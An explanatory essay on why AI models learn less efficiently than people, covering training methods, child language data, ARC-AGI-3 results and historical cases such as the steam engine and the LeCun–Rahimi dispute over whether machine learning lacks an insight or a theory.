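# Does machine learning lack an engineering insight or a theory? Explanations of the gap with human learning

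## How machines learn today and what could explain the gap with people

People learn new skills from far less data than artificial intelligence (AI) models need. They also cope better with unfamiliar situations and keep learning as they work. These differences make up the learning gap, which persists even though leading models pass licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software. Researchers disagree about its cause, and in particular about whether the field lacks a learning method that someone could find by experiment or a theory that nobody has developed yet.

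### Weights, loss and gradient descent

Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple calculating units. The numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next are called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them when the model makes mistakes, so that it does better next time (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). For a neural network, learning usually means changing the weights.

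The loss is a single number that measures how far the model's output is from the target. Gradient descent is the standard way to lower it. For each weight, the algorithm computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. It then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the loss. The size of the move is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, a small number engineers choose.

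One step is easy to do by hand. Take a model with a single weight, y = wx, and a single training example, in which x = 2 should give y = 4. Start from w = 0. The model predicts 0, and the squared error is (0 − 4)² = 16. The gradient of (wx − y)² with respect to w is 2x(wx − y), which here comes to 2 × 2 × (0 − 4) = −16. The minus sign means that the loss falls as w rises. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update is:

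new w = 0 − 0.1 × (−16) = 1.6

The prediction moves from 0 to 3.2, and the loss drops from 16 to 0.64. A second step takes w to 1.92 and the prediction to 3.84, and further steps approach w = 2, where the loss is zero. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would have overshot to w = 4.8 and a prediction of 9.6, further from 4 than the starting prediction, and each later step would have increased the error. A large model is trained the same way, but each step adjusts all its weights at once using a batch of examples, and training takes many thousands of steps.

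The toy model also shows why fitting the data is not enough. The rules y = 2x, y = x + 2 and y = x² all fit the example, since each turns 2 into 4, but for x = 3 they give 6, 5 and 9. This model will answer 6 because its designer allowed it only to multiply by a constant. A learner's inductive bias, or prior, is whatever makes it favour some conclusions over others before it sees the data. With this prior, the model can learn y = 2x from one example but cannot learn y = x² from any amount of data.

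### Pretraining

The first and largest stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data, most of it text. Software cuts the text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of about 1.6 on that token, and one that gave it 0.8 has a loss of about 0.2. Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower the loss.

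The text supplies the answers, so nobody has to mark them, and developers can train models on almost everything people have written down. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the OpenAI co-founder said the main strength of pretraining is that there is a great deal of data and developers do not have to think hard about which data to use. He described the data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text".

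According to Bengio and colleagues, a pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers measure the amount of computation as compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

A pretrained model continues text. Developers train it further to solve problems, in part with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its actions. In an early form, the rewards came from people's ratings of the model's answers. A newer form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning,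 coding and computer use.

*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating practice tasks automatically, describes the usual training loop. The model receives a question and writes several candidate solutions. A checking program gives each correct solution a reward of 1 and each incorrect one a reward of 0. A gradient step then makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. If the question is 17 × 24 and three of eight attempts end in 408, the update reinforces whatever reasoning the model wrote in those three attempts, without anyone showing it how to multiply.

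The loop can only strengthen what the model already does sometimes, so if all eight attempts fail, there is nothing to reinforce. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) points out that developers therefore also buy large numbers of worked examples from human experts, so that the model can get the right answer in some of its attempts.

The reward also comes late. A model may take thousands of steps before it produces an answer. In the simplest version of the method, which Sutskever described to Patel, the grade on that answer then serves as the training signal for every step, good or bad. A value function, which estimates during a task how well things will turn out, would help. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows at once that something went wrong, without playing to the end. Sutskever said in November 2025 that value functions did not yet play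 a prominent role in training language models, though he expected them to.

### In-context learning and fixed weights

Models can also learn from examples or instructions in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. If you tell a model that a ★ b means "double a and add b" and ask for 3 ★ 4, it will answer 10, even though its training data probably never used the symbol that way. A single example is often enough. But what the model learns lasts only while the text remains in its context, so you would have to define ★ again in a new conversation.

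A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, although developers do release updated versions. This is also true of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes how an agent that resolves a difficult customer request today therefore starts from zero when the same request arrives tomorrow.

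One practical reason to leave the weights alone is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned before. In an extreme case, the one-weight model has learned that 2 gives 4 and is then trained on a new example in which 1 gives 5. Its weight moves from 2 to 5, so it now turns 2 into 10. A large network has far more capacity, but gradient descent on new data does not by itself protect old skills. Another reason, noted in *In-Cell Learning* (2026), is that benchmark results, safety reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one exact set of weights, so a model that kept changing would keep losing its certification.

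Developers can work around fixed weights by giving an agent a store of written notes to search. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes such a store, tested one on simulated banking customers. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from about 25% to about 40% when it was corrected after each failure. But the agent saw each task four times, so the gain is stronger evidence of remembering solutions than of applying them to new tasks. A few research systems do train the weights during use, including the one described in *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026).

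### Three parts of the gap: learning to drive

Learning to drive shows the three parts of the learning gap in a familiar setting.

The first part of the gap is the amount of data. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and teenagers learning to drive do well by this standard. *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016) gives the usual recommendation in the United States as 50 hours of supervised practice. Transformer compares a similar figure with the record of the driverless-car company Waymo, whose system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison is not quite fair, since a teenager has spent some sixteen years seeing and moving about before the first lesson, but few researchers think this experience closes the gap.

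The second part, generalization, means performing well on cases that differ from those learned from. People are good at this but not perfect. In *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) interviewed 13 newly qualified drivers in the north of England over three months. Seven said that switching to a different car had set them back, and one compared it to learning again. But participants said that with a little more experience, they could apply what they knew from one driving situation to another. Models can fail in stranger ways. Transformer describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to predict turn-by-turn directions in New York City almost without error. The researchers found that the models' internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes. The models could give near-perfect directions for familiar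 trips without an accurate map, but a driver needs one when a road is closed.

The third part is continual learning, which means acquiring new skills and knowledge during use without losing old ones. People keep learning to drive after they pass the test. Crash rates are highest just after people start to drive alone, and Simons-Morton and Ehsani report that drivers learn the most in their first 1,000 miles and six months of independent driving, then improve more slowly for years. A language model with fixed weights doesn't improve in this way. Anything it works out during use is lost unless it stays in the prompt or in the model's notes.

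### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four broad explanations of why people are ahead.

- Current models may simply be too small. Scaling means improving a model by raising its size, data or compute while the method stays the same. Larger models tend to get more out of each example, so on this view the gap should narrow as companies go on building.
- The field may lack an engineering insight: a change of method that researchers can state briefly, build with existing concepts and judge by experiment before anyone can explain why it works.
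- It may instead lack a theoretical foundation, meaning concepts or theorems without which nobody could say what to build, or tell whether they had succeeded. More experiments of the present kind would then not be enough.
- People may owe their lead to inherited advantages. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain, so a child starts with useful priors about the world, while a network starts from random weights.

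These explanations can be true together. A new method's advantage might appear only in a very large model, and a theory might lead someone to that method. Inheritance and insight also overlap as explanations, because evolution could have given people a better way of learning rather than knowledge of the world, and engineers might be able to copy it. The explanation may also differ from one skill to another. Sutskever told Patel that evolution has probably given people a great deal for vision, hearing and movement, but probably not for mathematics and coding, which hardly existed until recently.

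## How large the gap in learning is

A model's abilities are a poor guide to how well it learns. Two students can get the same mark even if one did a hundred times as many exercises. Measuring the learning gap therefore means comparing how much experience people and models need to reach the same result.

### Skill and efficiency in mathematics

Models have now helped to settle mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, working with Anthropic's model Claude. OpenAI has produced a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves under an outside force. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the organisers of a series of tests for AI systems see these results as a sign that the strongest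 models can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, shows that a model can be highly skilled and still learn poorly. It proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. But its low scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, puzzled OpenAI, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). People can solve all of these games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, the record until Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

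Models learn to do research mathematics by pretraining on trillions of words and then doing reinforcement learning on large numbers of problems with checkable answers. No mathematician has read or practised nearly that much.

### Counting words

Language is where researchers can count both sides. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, estimate that a child has been exposed to between 100 million and 1 billion words by age 13. For large models they give about 10 trillion words, citing a 2025 report by the Chinese company DeepSeek. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 13 trillion tokens. In powers of ten:

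10¹³ ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁴

10¹³ ÷ 10⁸ = 10⁵

So the model has had between ten thousand and a hundred thousand times as many words as the 13-year-old. Even at the higher rate, a child would need about 130,000 years to take in as many. Even a mathematician who read for four hours a day for 20 years, at 250 words a minute, would get through about 440 million words. The model has had more than 20,000 times as many.

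The ratio is larger for younger children, who already talk. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) puts the upper bound on the words a child hears by age three at 30 to 40 million, which makes the ratio roughly 300,000.

These figures compare how many words a model and a child receive without holding constant what they learn. A leading model has also learned programming, law and many languages, so a model that only had to match a 13-year-old might need far fewer than 10¹³ words. The child's word count also leaves out everything the child sees and touches. A fairer test is to give a model about as much language as a child gets and compare the results.

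### Models trained on child-sized data

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, is a contest to train the best language model on a limited amount of text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which allow fewer than 10 million and fewer than 100 million words of training text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that entrants may go through the text up to ten times and use as much compute as they like, so the main constraint is data. The fourth challenge, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), extends the contest beyond English.

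The 2026 tests, listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), cover grammar, world knowledge and keeping track of things in a story. They also measure how closely a model resembles people, for example by comparing when it learns each word with when children do. The small models have done badly on these comparisons with people. Mayer Martins and colleagues, who entered the 2025 challenge, compared their models and two official baselines with human data on the age at which children learn words, reading speed and eye movements. Every correlation was below 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

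Their main model was also weak at following a story. After ten passes over 90 million words, it correctly identified where things had ended up in 30.3% of cases. A further round of training, in which a larger model graded its stories, raised this to 33.1%. Entrants keep finding better methods, but scores this low suggest that current methods do not reach a child's command of language when trained on about as many words as a child encounters.

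### Grammar from 10 million and 100 million words

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tested rules of English that children learn even though they rarely hear sentences that would settle what the rule is. For example, "The dog that can swim is hungry" becomes a yes/no question by moving "is" to the front. A child who instead moved the first auxiliary verb, "can", would say "Can the dog that swim is hungry?" Sentences that rule out the wrong rule make up well under 1% of what children hear. Linguists have long argued from cases like this that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar.

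The study covered three other rules:

- Reflexives: "Anna's brother hurt himself" is correct, and "herself" would be wrong even though Anna comes first.
- Islands, the parts of a sentence that a question cannot reach into: from "He laughed because she dropped the vase", nobody forms "What did he laugh because she dropped?"
- *Wanna*: "Who do you want to laugh?" does not shorten to "Who do you wanna laugh?"

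Yang and colleagues trained small models based on the design of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. In the datasets of up to 50 million words, about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. They then tested each model on 500 pairs of sentences for each of nine constructions, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence in each pair. A model got a pair right if it assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing would give 50%. The figures for children come from earlier experiments.

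| Rule | Model, 10 million words | Model, 100 million words | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 55.0% | 51.9% | 38% (about 3 to 4½) | 80% (about 4½ to 6) |
| Reflexives | 53.4% | 73.1% | 57.5% (4 to 4½) | 89.4% (6 to 6½) |
| Islands | 67.9% | 81.5% | 55–67% (3 to 4) | 78–93% (4 to 5) |
| *Wanna* | 64.9% | 92.1% | – | – |
| Average | 60.3% | 74.7% | – | – |

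The models did learn something from 10 million words, even when Yang and colleagues removed every sentence that directly demonstrated the rules. This weakens the case for inborn grammar. But children improve much faster. By age five they have heard between 6 and 60 million words, depending on the estimate, and they then master reflexives within about a year. The models were still at 73% after 100 million words, and they had learned almost nothing about yes/no questions.

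The original GPT-2 gives a rough estimate of how much more language a model uses than a child to reach the same skill. It trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or about 7 billion words at six characters a word, and got 78.7% of the yes/no questions right, close to the older children's 80%. On this rule, the model used something like 100 to 1,000 times as much language as a child for a similar result. That gap is large, but much smaller than one would infer from the raw word counts. This is only one rule, though, and on reflexives GPT-2 scored 77.5%, still well behind the six-year-olds.

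The children had to produce sentences or act them out, while the models only assigned probabilities. Yang and colleagues warn that their scores therefore can't be compared directly, so the speed of improvement is a better guide than any single pair of percentages.

They also tried building three human-like biases into models trained on 10 million words. One model was first trained on an artificial language of nested brackets, another was given help with sentence structure, and a third had a short memory that grew during training. The last two did better on broad tests of grammar, but none of the three improved consistently on the rules in the study. A different bias might work, or these three may have been poorly implemented.

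### Word learning speeds up in children

A child may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, and a few years later pick up "ibex" from one trip to the zoo. Frank set out to measure this change using data from 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Their parents had filled in vocabulary checklists at least three times, so Frank could follow each child's progress word by word.

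In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow with age raised to a power, κ (kappa):

odds at the later age = odds at the earlier age × (later age ÷ earlier age)^κ

If κ is 1, an hour of hearing language counts for the same amount at any age, and if it is above 1, later hours count for more. Estimates of κ across the five datasets ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

Suppose a child of 18 months has a 5% chance of saying a certain word, or odds of 1 to 19. By 24 months the child is a third older. With κ = 1, the odds would rise by a third, and the chance would still be under 7%. With κ = 10.6, the odds rise about 21-fold, and the chance is about 53%.

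For comparison, Frank trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of transcribed conversations with children, roughly the number of words a three-year-old has heard. The models' exponent was around 1. To check that repeating the same text had not caused this, Frank trained 180 models on different amounts of text, from half a million to 24 million words, and they did not speed up either.

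The models' overall progress followed a simple formula, in which D is the number of words and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data:

loss = E + B ÷ D^0.32

Each doubling of the data removes about 20% of the model's loss above E, whether it starts from one million words or ten million. Children get increasing returns from more data over the same range, so their advantage grows during their first three years as they get better at learning words.

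Frank suggests two kinds of reason. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they mature, and they also learn to learn, using the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. The first would be largely an inherited advantage, but engineers might be able to reproduce the second.

The measurements do not separate the two, since Frank fitted curves to existing records rather than running an experiment on the children. Parents also report what a child says, so some of the speeding up may come from the child getting better at speaking. And GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the result leaves open whether a much larger model would begin to learn faster as it goes.

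### Learning unfamiliar games

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. On this view, skill at a task is by itself weak evidence of intelligence, because a designer can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or practice. A program may beat every human chess player and still be unable to learn draughts. Given the same prior knowledge and the same experience, the more intelligent of two learners gets further on an unfamiliar task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, accordingly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn whatever people can learn, as efficiently as they do.

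ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closest to measuring this directly. It consists of turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things. Later levels combine what the player discovered in earlier ones. The games require only basic ideas that people share, such as what an object is. There are 25 public games and two sets of 55 that the organisers hold back, according to *Schema* (2026).

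The score depends on how many actions a player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the rule for each level:

score = (actions by the human baseline ÷ actions by the AI)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight. The organisers had hoped this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

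At the launch, the highest score among leading models was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. Eight months later, the strongest models scored at or near the maximum. The table combines ARC Prize's results page with figures from Faisal.

| Model | Listed | Standard setup | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
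| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It worked out each game's rules, wrote them in its own compact notation and used these notes to plan its moves.

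The two columns differ because of memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. In the setup that gave GPT-6 Astra its 99.9%, the model's earlier reasoning stays available from one move to the next, and software condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI had found in July that this made a great difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the high score to this surrounding software.

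But people do not have to forget their thoughts after every move, so the more generous setup seems the fairer test of how fast a model can work out a game. The lower scores still suggest that models are not yet good at deciding what to write down for themselves.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of current methods, called GPT-6 Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but said that nobody yet knows how robust its ability is. He expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. GPT-6 Astra was also efficient only in the number of actions it took. Running it in the more generous setup cost about $19,000, or some $340 a game if it played all 55 in the set.

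### Learning from the prompt

The ARC-AGI-3 scores are the strongest evidence that the gap is smaller than the word counts imply, because a model that masters a new game this way learns it in context, with fixed weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system, which runs on a model that anyone can download. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, then records confirmed rules, failed guesses and scripts it may reuse in its own files. Frieder trained no weights on the test games. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics card.

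In-context learning is fast with language too. A model can learn to translate a rare language from a single grammar book in its prompt, which is far less than any child hears. A smaller example is a test proposed by critics of language models, in which the invented word "glart" means both a group of alien creatures and the action of pleasing. The model has to decide whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), both professional linguists, admit in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that they were not sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics had intended, and added that the answer might change if the new verb arranged its subject and object differently from "please". Futrell and Mahowald do not recommend judging models by single prompts, but the example is hard to explain as recall of the training data.

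Frank notes that this kind of learning usually emerges only after a model has trained on vastly more data than a child receives. It also seems to depend on how strong the model is. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%, although they scored 78% and 61% on the previous version of the test, which used static puzzles. Frieder's result shows that careful engineering can make up for much of this shortfall.

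The apparent size of the gap therefore depends on how we count pretraining. If pretraining is part of the model's experience, the model needed about 10¹³ words to become a quick learner. If it is closer to human evolution, the fair comparison is between human learning and learning in the prompt, and little of the gap remains on these games.

### Which parts of the gap are well measured

The best-established part of the gap is the difference in how much language children and models learn from. The estimate for children is uncertain by a factor of ten, but that matters little when the gap is a factor of at least ten thousand. The grammar and vocabulary studies are reliable about small models, since the researchers controlled the training data. They are less reliable about the comparison with children, who did different tasks. They also provide little evidence about the sample efficiency of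 today's largest models, because the models they tested are a thousand times smaller.

ARC-AGI-3 is especially useful for comparing generalization because people and leading models play the same games and are scored in the same units. But the games are small worlds with fixed rules, and there is much less evidence outside them. For instance, the comparison between learner drivers and Waymo's cars lacks a common test of how well each drives after training.

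Continual learning is the least well measured of the three parts, though it may matter most to people who use AI agents. The usual evidence is that people have had to correct an agent for the same mistake twice, which does not measure how much faster a new employee would learn the same job.

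## What separates an engineering insight from a theoretical foundation

Researchers may be able to close the gap between machine and human learning without understanding it. Engineers have often built things that worked long before anyone could explain them, and researchers who think the field lacks an engineering insight expect that to happen again, while those who think it lacks a theoretical foundation expect experiments to keep failing until someone works out what they should aim for.

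### Three tests

If machine learning lacks an engineering insight, builders can find it with existing concepts and a good experiment, whereas if it lacks a theoretical foundation, they first need new concepts or theorems. The distinction doesn't depend on importance, since an insight can transform a field and a foundation can be one short theorem.

Three questions help to tell them apart.

- Could someone have stated the idea with concepts already in use? "Lower the learning rate as training goes on" is a complete instruction to anyone who trains neural networks. "Give the model common sense" is not, because a programmer would first have to decide what common sense consists of.
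- Could people have measured success before they understood the idea? If a change to the training method lowers the loss on new text, the improvement is real whether or not anyone can account for it.
- Did the explanation come afterwards? This question only works in hindsight, and the answer can mislead, since a theory may exist for years without the inventor having used it.

The learning gap is hard to measure. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how benchmarks allow AI to advance without theory, because researchers can keep only what raises the score. Nguyen suggests that models may still be poor at long-term continual learning partly because nobody has a strong benchmark for it. The lack of a benchmark is not in itself the lack of a theory, but if researchers tried to design a benchmark and could not work out what it should measure, they would lack a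 concept, and that would count as a missing foundation.

### The steam engine

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an English ironworker, and his partner John Calley installed the first working piston steam engine at a mine near Dudley Castle. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. According to the Linda Hall Library, Newcomen essentially combined Thomas Savery's steam pump with a piston that Denis Papin had demonstrated only as a model. In the 1760s James Watt realised that cooling and reheating the cylinder at every stroke wasted most of the heat, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel.

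Both inventions pass the tests for an insight. Any good mechanic could follow a description of them, and a mine owner could judge an engine by how much water it raised for each bushel of coal. The theory was still missing in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's engine. That year the French engineer Sadi Carnot complained in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that the theory of steam engines was "very little understood" and that people were still trying to improve them "almost by chance". Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson set out the laws of thermodynamics in 1850 and 1851. The steam engine is usually said to have come a century before thermodynamics, which is about right if thermodynamics began with Carnot's book, but too short if it began with Clausius and Thomson.

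Inventors didn't need a theory of heat to think of Newcomen's engine, but they did need a theory of air pressure. Evangelista Torricelli had shown in the 1640s that the atmosphere exerts pressure, and Otto von Guericke then showed that this pressure could drive a piston against the pull of dozens of men. Papin's piston came out of this work.

### What a theory is for

A theory can lead someone to a method, explain why a method works, or guarantee how it will behave in untested conditions. A theory that does one of these may not help with the others.

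Carnot's theory mainly explained. An engine produces work as heat passes from a hot body to a cold one, and Carnot argued that, between the same two temperatures, no substance could do this better than any other. Later physicists turned the limit into a formula, with temperatures in kelvins, which start at absolute zero:

highest possible efficiency = 1 − (temperature of cold body ÷ temperature of hot body)

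With steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 K), an engine can convert at most 1 − 303/373, or about 19%, of its heat into work. Newcomen's engines converted less than 1%. Engineers could see from the formula that engines could be much more efficient, and that they should look for hotter steam rather than a substitute for steam. Carnot found this limit while wrongly believing that heat was a fluid that passed through the engine without loss.

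Seventy years later, the theory led to a new engine. In an 1893 book, Rudolf Diesel set out to design an engine that came close to Carnot's limit, and that attempt led to the high compression that makes diesel engines efficient. But boilers continued to explode, and the theory gave no guarantee against this because a limit on efficiency can't be used to predict when an iron plate will burst.

*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that engineers can make a valid safety case for a device only if they have a theory of it that tests have confirmed. Medicine suggests this is too strong. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane worked out how it acts on the body in 1971. Until then, doctors relied on trials and long experience, which are good evidence as long as new patients resemble earlier ones. That condition is harder to meet for AI because, as Nguyen points out, researchers have no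 reliable way to define when an input falls outside what a model's training has prepared it for.

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is now roughly where steam power was in 1824. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory is on its way, but they accept that researchers found today's training methods largely through trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice. Even without full explanations or guarantees, the field has built systems that prove theorems.

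An engineering insight without a theory may not lead to lasting progress. *Joel Mokyr* (2025), the Nobel Prize organisation's summary of the economic historian's work, credits him with showing that innovations keep leading to more innovations only if scientists can explain why they work. According to Econlib, this is because people who know how to do something, but not why it works, can run into dead ends.

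### The nuclear bomb

Nobody could have invented the nuclear bomb the way Newcomen invented his steam engine. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only about 600 grams of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. The United States exploded the first bomb in July 1945.

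The arithmetic of a chain reaction shows why the physics had to come first. If each nucleus that splits causes k others to split on average, then after n rounds one split has led to kⁿ. With k = 0.9, 80 rounds give 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.0002, and the reaction dies out. With k = 2, they give 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium-235. In a lump smaller than the critical mass, k stays below 1, so someone who put together half the necessary uranium would get no explosion and no obvious sign of being on the right track. Physicists could count neutrons to see how close they were, but only because they had a theory that explained why the count mattered.

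A poor steam engine still pumps some water, so mechanics could improve it step by step. They could also afford to build many engines, whereas separating enough uranium-235 for one bomb took enormous factories more than a year.

Even here, theory had limits. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission by experiment, while looking for something else. Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was also too low by a factor of about 80, since a bare sphere of uranium-235 must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction. But the estimate was good enough to show that an aircraft could carry a bomb, and the British government took the idea seriously because of it.

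So the two cases differ in how much time and money an attempt takes and in whether a half-right attempt gives useful feedback. Machine learning is usually closer to steam in both ways. Researchers can try an idea on a small model in hours, and a half-right idea often brings a small gain. But a new learning method might do nothing until all its parts were in place, or until the model was very large. Small experiments would then be as uninformative as tests on lumps of uranium too small to sustain a chain reaction.

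### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 the Google researcher Ali Rahimi told NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that "machine learning has become alchemy". Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that Rahimi granted that alchemy had worked up to a point, since alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. But they believed they could also turn base metals into gold, and scientists later had to dismantle their theories. Rahimi worried most about where people would use such methods. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes him as saying that alchemy is fine for photo-sharing services, but that he wanted systems that govern health care and public debate to rest on "rigorous, reliable, verifiable knowledge".

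Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory and the computer before computer science. This happens, he said, because theorists naturally study simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it matters in practice.

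LeCun also thought the demand for theory had done harm. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge on a good solution. He compared choosing methods for their theory to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them elsewhere.

Both men softened their positions. Rahimi answered within hours that the rigour he was asking for was "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun had already accepted that the field needs to understand its methods better, and he now agreed that simple theorems are good for teaching. But he doubted that there would be simple theorems about neural networks.

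LeCun and Rahimi were largely talking about different uses of theory. LeCun had a good case that engineers can find a method without theory to guide them. Rahimi was asking for explanations and guarantees, which still matter when machine learning is used to treat hospital patients, even though Watt improved the steam engine without them.

LeCun's list also includes inventions that had relevant theory behind them. Radio did come before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves in the 1860s, some twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. The machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert went further in VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, objecting that engineers of this kind had historically built on natural science and so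 understood the underlying mechanisms. That was true of radio but not of the steam engine, as Carnot's complaint shows.

Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) agrees with LeCun about building things, but argues that people who want to understand can start with what they already see clearly and work outwards. A later post on the same blog, *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, supports LeCun with a case from 1992, when three researchers argued from statistical theory that neural networks would not manage difficult tasks unless people built in the important features by hand. They turned out to be completely wrong.

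LeCun has continued to ask for a theory. According to *A Reflection on Learning from Data* (2021), he defended trial and error in a later lecture as legitimate but inefficient. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Preetum Nakkiran said that people now understand deep learning better, but in a less formal and provable way than many had hoped.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) takes LeCun's view to an extreme, arguing that practice may permanently stay ahead of theory in systems as complex as language models. The steam engine is a poor precedent for this, since scientists did later develop a theory of it. Simon and colleagues note that researchers can record every weight and gradient in a neural network, so the obstacle is complexity rather than missing measurements.

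### Sutskever's "machine learning principle"

Sutskever told Patel that the way people learn points to "some machine learning principle", and that he had opinions on it but could not discuss them in detail. Suppose the principle were a new way of computing the training signal. It would be an engineering insight if another laboratory could build it from a one-page description and its model then learned English grammar from as few words as a child hears, even if nobody could explain why it worked.

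Suppose instead the principle was that a learner should apply each lesson to every situation that is similar in the ways that matter. Nobody could program this without an exact account of which similarities matter. If that account required new mathematics, the principle would depend on a theoretical foundation.

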